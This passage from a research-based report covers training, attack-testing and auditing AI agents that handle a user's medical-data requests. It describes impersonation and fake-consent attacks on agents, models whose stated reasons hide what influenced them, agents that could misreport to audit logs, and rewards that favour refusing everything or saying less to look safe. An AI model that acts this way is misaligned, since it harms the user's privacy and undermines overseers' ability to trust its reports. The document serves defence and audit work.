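| Keywords, as in Lan and colleagues | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge with annotators' notes | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The trained reward model reduced leaks the most, but the agent also left out more of what the recipient needed. Tamber and colleagues hadn't trained the reward model on omissions because annotators flagged too few of them. When the reward doesn't penalize omissions, an agent can lower its leak rate by saying less.

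In testing, too, refusals can make a model look safer than it is. In *Capable but Careless*, GPT-5.4 leaked information in 18.8% of all tasks, but in 32.4% of the tasks it didn't refuse.

Tamber and colleagues discourage near-empty messages by subtracting up to four points when a message has less than half the average word count of the two originals. This penalty is sensible for an agent that writes work emails, but it would be a mistake for Maria's agent because a one-line refusal is the right reply to a stranger.

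The trained models remained far behind the best large ones. Without this training, GPT-5.5 avoided both errors in 63.2% of the test scenarios. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how much the method would improve a strong model.

### Practice against an opponent

The people who receive messages in these datasets aren't trying to extract anything. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models on exchanges such as bargaining, in which the other side benefits from learning the user's secrets. After each reply, an opponent model that hasn't seen the private facts tries to infer them. A judge compares its guesses with the truth and also rates how well the reply served the user. The reward is

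$$R = U - 0.5L,$$

where $U$ is usefulness and $L$ is the share of private information the opponent recovered, weighted by severity.

The opponent catches leaks that a list of forbidden facts would miss. For example, an agent might make a tenant's budget easy to guess without ever stating it. When Huang and colleagues scored replies directly against the list instead of using the opponent, the trained model's leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher.

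For Llama-3.1-8B, training reduced leakage from 37.0% to 5.6% and slightly improved usefulness. A prompt about loyalty reduced leakage to 19.3%. Two trained models kept 82.5% and 86.5% of their improvement against an opponent they had never practiced with. In the remaining failures, the agent typically added an unrequested supporting fact to a legitimate request. Huang and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to lie instead of withholding information. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies and were about as common before training.

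These figures measure how much one reply reveals to an opponent who starts with no knowledge of the user, but Maria's insurer already has years of her claims and can send more requests.

Huang and colleagues also trained models to ignore manipulative text when choosing between options. A model earned the full reward for a correct choice only if its stated reasons relied on evidence the user had authorized. Maria's agent likewise needs to rely on evidence she has authorized when the sender of a letter claims that she has already agreed.

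*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) proposes training agents in pairs of simulated worlds that share the same task and differ only in the user's private details. Ideally, nobody could tell from the agent's actions which world it was in. The paper found that agents leak information through vague wording that a judge looking for disclosures misses. For example, "a sensitive matter from a few years ago" doesn't mention depression, but Maria's agent wouldn't write it if her file contained only knee scans.

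### What a simulated requester and defender learned

In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) alternated between improving the agent that requests data and the agent that holds it, rewriting their instructions without changing the models' weights. After each batch of conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro analyzed them and proposed better instructions for one side. In one scenario, a lawyer's agent has information about a client's alleged crimes, and a pen pal's agent tries to obtain it by email.

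Their leakage score is 100% if every secret comes out in the defender's first action, and 0% if none ever does. On five training scenarios, it changed as follows:

| Change | Requester's method | Defender's method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Asks directly | Follows general privacy advice | 3.4% |
| New requester | Invents urgency and claims consent | Unchanged | 76.0% |
| New defender | Unchanged | Asks the person concerned and waits for an answer | 2.5% |
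| New requester | Poses as that person and sends the consent | Unchanged | 42.2% |
| New defender | Unchanged | Checks the sender's account at every step | 7.1% |

The impersonation was crude, because the requester sent the false consent from its own account. Zhang and Yang think it would never fool a person. But in a small live test, it worked on an agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser in three of five attempts. Further searching found no attack that worked better against the last defense.

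That defense transferred well to new situations. Across 100 other scenarios, it held the score to 4.9% against the strongest adapted attacks, compared with 32.4% for the previous defense. It transferred less reliably between models. GPT-4.1 leaked nothing with the final instructions, but the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano scored 16.1%, barely below its 17.1% with the previous instructions. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models can't follow such a detailed procedure.

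Practice against an opponent also showed that a defense can look stronger than it is. When the researchers simply asked a leading model to write a thorough defense, the defense scored 1.4% at first. Searching for attacks aimed at that defense raised the score to 46.3%.

The final defense reduced the agent's share of helpful actions on ordinary messages to 31.2%, from 93.4% with the original instructions. Adding one sentence that told the agent to deal promptly with anything unrelated to sensitive information raised the share to 96.2% without increasing leaks.

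However, the sentence didn't reduce the number of questions. Both improved defenses ask the person concerned about every request for sensitive data that seems genuine. The search measured only leaks, so it didn't select for defenses that asked less often.

### Penalties for three kinds of mistake

A reward for Maria's agent should count needless questions as well as wrong grants and wrong refusals. For each document $i$ in a request, let $y_i$ be 1 if she would release it and 0 if she wouldn't. The agent releases the document ($r_i = 1$), withholds it ($h_i = 1$) or asks about it ($q_i = 1$), and the other two values are 0. Let $n_i$ be 1 if a question would be needless because her instructions or past decisions already settle the answer. Then

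$$R = -\sum_i \left[\, w_G\, r_i (1-y_i) + w_R\, h_i\, y_i + w_Q\, q_i\, n_i \,\right].$$

The three weights are the penalties for a wrong grant, a wrong refusal and a needless question. They correspond to the losses in the expected-loss rule, so $w_G$ should be larger for psychiatric records than for a bill. Scoring each document separately also rewards the agent for narrowing a request correctly.

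Suppose the agent practices on 100 single-document requests. Maria's record clearly supports approval for 60 and refusal for 20. The other 20 are unclear, and she would approve half of them. A careful but imperfect agent asks about the unclear ones, wrongly grants 2 of the clear refusals and wrongly refuses 3 of the clear approvals. An agent that always refuses makes 70 wrong refusals, and one that always asks puts 80 needless questions to her. Their total penalties depend on the weights:

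| $w_G$, $w_R$, $w_Q$ | Careful agent | Always refuses | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 1, 1 | **43** | 70 | 80 |
| 100, 1, 1 | 203 | **70** | 80 |
| 20, 1, 0.1 | 43 | 70 | **8** |

If the first row reflects how much these mistakes harm Maria, the careful agent is the best of the three. Multiplying the penalty for wrong grants by five gives the agent that refuses everything a better score, and reducing the penalty for asking questions to almost zero favors the agent that always asks.

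An agent that refuses everything can be hard to retrain. Lan and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, train the agent by comparing several answers to the same request, and it learns from the differences in their scores. If every answer is a refusal, the scores are all the same and the agent has nothing to learn from.

Real training runs are often less sensitive to the weighting than the table suggests. Lan's dissertation tested five weightings, from counting required facts four times as much as restricted ones to the reverse. Across that range, the overall leak rate on PrivacyLens fell only from 38.5% to 32.3%, and helpfulness from 2.12 to 2.01.

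Choosing the reward's weights still means judging whose losses matter. Huang and colleagues' reward gives 0.5 to a fully useful reply that reveals every secret and 0 to silence. That trade-off may be tolerable when the secret is how much rent someone would pay, but it would be a bad one when the secret is Maria's psychiatric history.

### What training cannot fix

Even with a good reward, an agent may not learn to handle rare requests, because its training set may not include any. PrivacyAlign's training set has 1,150 examples. If one request in 10,000 has some unusual and very harmful feature, a random sample of that size has about an 11% chance of containing one. Developers can add such cases deliberately, but only if they think of them.

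Some users will also differ from the people who supplied the labels. Tamber and colleagues' annotators all spoke fluent English, and the researchers warn that a single reward can hide legitimate disagreement. For a new user, the agent has no past choices it could use to correct for this.

Requesters can adapt after the agent's release, while its weights stay fixed until the next update. If the model is public, an attacker can practice against a private copy. Huang and colleagues' opponent didn't learn during training, so their results show resistance to an unfamiliar opponent but not to one that has studied the agent.

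Training also can't protect Maria from the company that sets the reward. If the penalty is 20 for a wrong grant and 1 for a wrong refusal, an agent that can only grant or refuse should grant only when she is at least 95% likely to approve. If the company lowers the penalty for a wrong grant to 2, that threshold falls to 67%. A company that earns commission from insurers would have a reason to make this change, and Maria couldn't detect it from the agent's explanations.

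### Training or rules outside the model

A rule that a separate program enforces avoids several of these problems. The rule "Only Maria can release her depression records" works the first time anyone asks for them, however persuasive the request is. Maria can also read the rule and change it in a minute, whereas changing a trained habit takes new examples and another training run.

*PrivAct* (2026), which trains privacy preferences into a model, argues against relying on outside controls because prompts and checking agents often need tailoring to each scenario and give attackers more to attack. The added exposure to attack is mainly a problem for checks that use another language model, since a simple program never reads the requester's letter. But the need for tailoring is a weakness of fixed rules, which cover only the requests somebody foresaw.

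The law can also require disclosure, for example of an earlier visa refusal on an immigration application. An agent with a strong habit of withholding might omit something that Maria is legally required to declare on her insurance application. Huang and colleagues left out such cases, but suggest that software around the model could enforce these duties.

Lan and colleagues regard training and outside defenses as complementary, and Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* presents their method alongside PrivacyChecker, a separate checking module. The dissertation leaves comparing the two approaches directly and testing them together to future work, so how best to divide the work between them is still a matter of judgment. Rules suit limits that Maria can state in advance and that would be harmful to break even once, including the rule that her approval counts only if it comes from her own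 account. Within those limits, a trained model can decide whether a claim for knee exercises requires all six pages of the surgeon's notes.

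## Auditing the decisions

Maria will not notice most of her agent's mistakes. If it wrongly refuses the physiotherapist's request, she may notice only that her exercises don't suit her knee. If it wrongly sends the surgeon's notes to the insurer, she may never find out. Somebody therefore has to check the agent's past decisions and test it with new requests.

### What a decision record must hold

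An auditor should be able to reconstruct a decision without relying on the agent's later account of it. This requires a record of the request, the proof of identity, the rule or earlier decision behind the answer, the answer itself, the data released and the time when access ends. The record should also identify the version of the agent, because a newer model might answer differently. For the physiotherapist, it could look like this:

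| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | April 14, 10:32. Elm Street Physiotherapy asks to view the knee scan report, to plan exercises |
| Proof of identity | Valid clinic signature; current physiotherapy license; surgeon's referral to this clinic |
| Basis | Maria's instruction of March 20: "My physiotherapist at the Elm Street clinic may see my knee scans to plan my treatment, until June" |
| Answer | Grant, under the instruction. The agent did not ask Maria |
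| Released | Document "knee-scan-report", view only. The hospital's log shows one viewing, at 10:34 |
| Expiry | Access token: April 14, 11:32. Instruction: May 31 |
| Version | Agent 4.1, rule set 12 |

The record quotes the instruction because Maria may change it later. It names the scan report without repeating its findings. The hospital supplies the viewing time, since the agent knows only that it gave permission. Refusals need the same kind of record so that an auditor can find wrong refusals as well as wrong grants.

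When the agent asks Maria, the record should include the exact text she saw and her reply. In the framework that Liu and colleagues propose, this evidence is signed and has its own identifier, which stays attached if one agent passes the permission to another. An auditor could then trace the second agent's access back to what Maria approved.

The proof of identity can become impossible to check. Hardt points out that agents' signing keys are short-lived and that nobody can look up a key once its issuer stops publishing it. He recommends saving the signed request, the key, the result of the check and a trusted timestamp while the key is still available.

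### Consent receipts

The hospital needs its own record to prove consent under the GDPR. *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (ISO/IEC TS 27560, 2023) offers a common structure for these records. An organization such as the hospital keeps the consent record and gives the person a consent receipt, which contains some or all of the same information.

Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024), in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA*, describe four sections of a consent record:

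- **Header.** The record's identifier, creation time and format.
- **Processing.** The purposes, the types of data, how long the organization will store them, and the privacy notice.
- **Parties.** The organizations involved and how to contact them.
- **Events.** Each change in the consent, such as given, refused, withdrawn or expired, with the time and who expressed it.

A receipt would let Maria compare the hospital's account with her agent's. If the receipt covers all her scans and the agent's record covers one report, somebody has made a mistake. The receipt's events section could also show that the agent answered for her. Pandit and colleagues use a vocabulary that distinguishes a party acting for itself from a representative, though the representatives they have in mind are parents and data intermediaries.

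However, a receipt can contain little more than an identifier and a reference to the organization's record, which would tell Maria almost nothing. Even a full consent record doesn't prove that the consent was valid, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show why an agent decided that a request matched Maria's instruction. Organizations may add fields for this, but the hospital and the agent would have to agree on them. They would also have to agree on how to exchange receipts, because ISO doesn't define a protocol for that.

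According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC TS 27560* (2026), ISO made the specification free to download in 2025 and is preparing a second edition about records of data processing in general. The new edition could suit a release that doesn't depend on consent. The revision was still under way in July 2026, according to StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies*.

### AAuth's audit endpoint and mission log

Hardt's AAuth protocol includes an audit endpoint, a web address where an agent reports what it has done. In his example, an agent planning a trip reports that it searched for flights to Tokyo and found 12 options. The user's person server adds the report to a mission log, which also contains the agent's access requests, its justifications, the answers, and any questions the user asked. The server can use the log to detect unusual behavior, alert the user or cancel the mission.

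An earlier sketch in *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) listed only the time, record holder, scope and decision for each access. The fuller log is much more useful to an auditor, who could see that an agent gave one reason for wanting a record and later used the record for something else.

Some of the log's entries are more reliable than others. The person server handles requests for access itself, so an agent can't keep them out of the log. But reports to the audit endpoint come from the agent, so a faulty or manipulated agent could email Maria's scan to a stranger without reporting it.

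The audit endpoint also works only within a mission, so the provider of Maria's agent would have to build a similar log for outside requests.

### Why a model's stated reason is weak evidence

A language model's explanation of a decision may not describe how the model reached it, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. A provider that stores the explanation as the reason for the decision may therefore record the wrong reason.

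Researchers often test a model's explanations by planting a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Newer models have the problem too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models chose the wrong answer a hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the explanation shown to the user diverged from the model's private reasoning, with rates ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

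Planted hints are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in decisions about jobs, loans and university places. Models assessed pairs of applications that differed in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where this changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious concern for one applicant and acceptable for the other. Maria's agent could likewise find a plausible-sounding reason for whatever answer it gives an insurer.

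A model's written reasoning can omit a factor that influenced its answer, even when the model can't solve the problem without that reasoning. Some researchers expect reasoning to be more trustworthy in such cases, because the model can't be justifying an answer it already had. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) examined difficult medical diagnoses that a model had less than a 1% chance of getting right without written reasoning. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and this influence almost never appeared in the reasoning.

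Written reasoning is still worth keeping. Bürger and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors that read coding models' reasoning reliably caught the models cheating. An auditor who reads "the insurer says this is urgent, so I'll skip the check" in the agent's reasoning has found a problem, but urgency may have influenced a decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the request. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Would this change your answer?* to investigate a model that misdescribed a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. After they changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. If Maria's agent says it refused the insurer because nobody had confirmed the purpose, the auditor can add a confirmation and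 run the request again. If the agent still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost Karvonen and colleagues only about $1 to $2. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict which changes would matter.

A decision is easier to check when it can be traced to a specific earlier decision. ARIEL, for example, applies a fixed rule to the user's earlier decisions, so it can record which decision and which rule it used. An auditor can confirm that Maria made the earlier decision, that the two requests differ in only one respect, and that the rule gives the recorded answer. The record is reliable evidence of how the program decided because it lists the steps the program followed.

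The answer can still be wrong, because a language model decides which data is more sensitive and which recipient Maria trusts more. The record should include those rankings so that she can see and correct them. Asking a model to reason in writing from her past choices is a poor substitute. When Flemings and colleagues tried this, the predictions became less accurate because the model made false statements about users' preferences and then relied on them.

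### Four tests an auditor can run

Records cover only the requests the agent has received. An auditor can learn more by sending test requests to a copy of the agent with an invented hospital file, so that a mistake releases no real data. The test results must stay out of Maria's history, or the agent might treat a test as one of her choices.

| Test | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
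| Planted requests with known answers | Wrong grants and wrong refusals | Situations the auditor didn't think of |
| Pairs that differ in one parameter | Influences that the agent doesn't mention, and differences that it ignores | Errors that affect both requests equally |
| Repeats of the same request | Inconsistent answers | An agent that is consistently wrong |
| Real decisions shown to Maria | Wrong predictions of her wishes | Decisions outside the sample, and her own mistakes |

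**Planted requests** need correct answers that nobody would dispute. If Maria has forbidden the release of her mental health records to insurers, the agent should refuse an insurer's request for them, however it is worded. The set must also include requests that the agent should approve, to catch wrong refusals.

An auditor can use pairs of requests that differ in one detail to test whether the agent ignores relevant details or reacts to irrelevant ones. The agent's answer should change if an insurer's purpose changes from settling a claim to marketing, but usually not if only the insurer's name changes.

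Suppose some insurers pay the agent's provider a commission. The auditor sends 200 pairs of requests that are identical except that one names a paying insurer and the other a non-paying one. The agent gives both requests the same answer in 180 pairs. In the other 20, it approves only the paying insurer's request 16 times and only the non-paying insurer's 4 times. If the commission made no difference, either insurer would be equally likely to be favored in each of these 20 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. That is good evidence of bias, provided the auditor used several insurers of each kind, so that one company's reputation couldn't explain the result.

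This result would be weaker evidence if the auditor had tested 20 possible influences and reported only this one, because some would look suspicious by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of influences tested. For 20 influences, the threshold is 0.25%, which this result would not meet.

Pairs can also show how often an influence matters. Let $p_1$ be the share of requests the agent approves when they claim to be urgent, and $p_0$ the share when they don't. Bürger and colleagues use the fraction

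$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

as a minimum estimate of how many of the approvals depended on the influence. If the agent approves 30% of the urgent requests and 24% of the others, $R$ is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. But this doesn't identify which approvals they were. Maria could learn that urgency affects a fifth of such approvals and still not know whether it affected the release of her own notes.

**Repeating the same request** shows how much the answer depends on chance. An agent that approves 2 of 30 identical requests for the surgeon's notes will probably pass a single test, but a requester who could ask ten times would get the notes about half the time. The auditor should repeat the request both with and without the agent's memory of earlier answers, since that memory may be the only thing keeping its answers consistent.

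**Showing Maria real decisions** is the only one of these tests that compares the agent's choices with her actual wishes. She should say what she would have decided before she sees what the agent did. She is unlikely to find a rare mistake in a small random sample. If one decision in 100 is wrong and she reviews five, she has about a 5% chance of seeing a wrong one. She should review all releases of highly sensitive records, plus a few routine grants and refusals.

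### How many tests are enough

Suppose the auditor plants 300 requests that the agent should refuse, and it refuses them all. The true rate of wrong grants may still be above zero. If the rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong grants in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

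| Tests with no wrong grant | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Lowering the upper limit on the rate of wrong grants from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many tests. One wrong grant in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the auditor would then need about 4,700 tests in total, with no other wrong grants, to show a rate below 0.1%. Only requests that the agent should refuse count toward these totals. If 200 of the 300 requests should have been approved, the limit would be about 3% even with no wrong grants.

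Maria will probably never receive 3,000 requests, so the provider or an outside auditor has to create them. The requests must differ in substance, because three hundred rewordings of ten basic requests could provide little more evidence than ten tests, for which the limit is 26%. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the auditor should repeat the tests after an update to the model or its rules.

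The calculation is valid only if each test is a separate random draw from the same set of requests, but a dishonest insurer would use each reply to choose its next request. If the agent wrongly releases the notes in response to one wording in 2,000, it has an 86% chance of passing 300 random tests, but an insurer that discovers the wording can use it every time. Zhang and Yang's search for attacks exposed weaknesses of this kind.

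The auditor can partly solve this by counting each whole conversation with an automated attacker as one test and resetting the agent afterward. If 300 such conversations produce no leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 1% per conversation. That figure applies only to the attacker tested, and a more capable one might extract data more often.

### Who audits, and who can read the log

Maria knows her own wishes best, but she has little time and can't see patterns across users. The provider has the access and staff to run thousands of tests, but it would be checking its own product and may earn money from the releases. An independent auditor would be better placed to look for bias toward the provider's interests, if it can choose its own tests and the provider can't suppress the results.

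The hospital can supply its own list of releases, and an auditor can match each release with a decision record. If a release has no record, either the agent failed to log a decision or somebody bypassed the agent. This check doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but it can't detect data that the agent sent from its own copies.

The log itself can harm Maria's privacy. Anyone who reads the entry "refused the insurer's request for depression records" learns that she has such records. Hardt acknowledges that saving old signatures and keys makes it easier to link a person's activities. According to Pandit and colleagues, ISO recommends keeping sensitive information out of consent records and receipts where possible, and otherwise masking it or using pseudonyms.

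Courts may also demand the logs. Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, raised this possibility at a webinar reported by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. An insurer disputing Maria's claim in court could try to obtain her agent's log and learn what she had refused to share.

The log should refer to documents by random identifiers, and Maria should control the key, which should be stored separately. An auditor looking for bias needs the type of document, the type of requester and the answer, but not her name. The requester's copy should leave out her private instructions, since quoting them would show the insurer what she wants to hide. The provider should delete detailed entries once the time for disputes has passed, because keeping them forever would create a second medical file. Some old mistakes will then be impossible to investigate.

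### After a wrong grant

If an audit finds that the agent wrongly gave the insurer access to the surgeon's notes, the first step is to revoke any remaining access. Under AAuth, the server that issued the token tells the hospital to stop accepting it. If the hospital doesn't support revocation or fails to respond, the token works until it expires, at most an hour after it was issued. The agent should not tell Maria that access has ended until the hospital confirms it or the token has expired.

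Maria also needs to know which pages the insurer could see, whether the hospital's log shows that the insurer opened them, and what the agent has done since. The agent should ask the insurer to delete its copies, stop using the information and confirm both in writing. Whether Maria can claim compensation, and from whom, depends partly on the authority she gave the agent.

Next, the provider has to find the cause. The record may show that the agent misread an instruction, accepted weak proof of identity or underestimated how sensitive the notes are. If the agent relied on a precedent, the provider can search the log for other releases based on it. The provider should also remove the wrong grant from Maria's history, or the agent may use it to justify another release.

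The correction should change only what caused the wrong decision. Telling the agent to be stricter with everyone could stop it from wrongly approving the insurer again, but could also make it refuse the physiotherapist. The provider should add the failed request to the planted tests, then rerun the whole set, including the requests the agent should approve.

None of this undoes the disclosure. Even if the insurer deletes the notes, Maria can't easily verify that it kept no copy or that the pricing department never saw them. The agent should therefore add the disclosed facts to its ledger of what the insurer knows.
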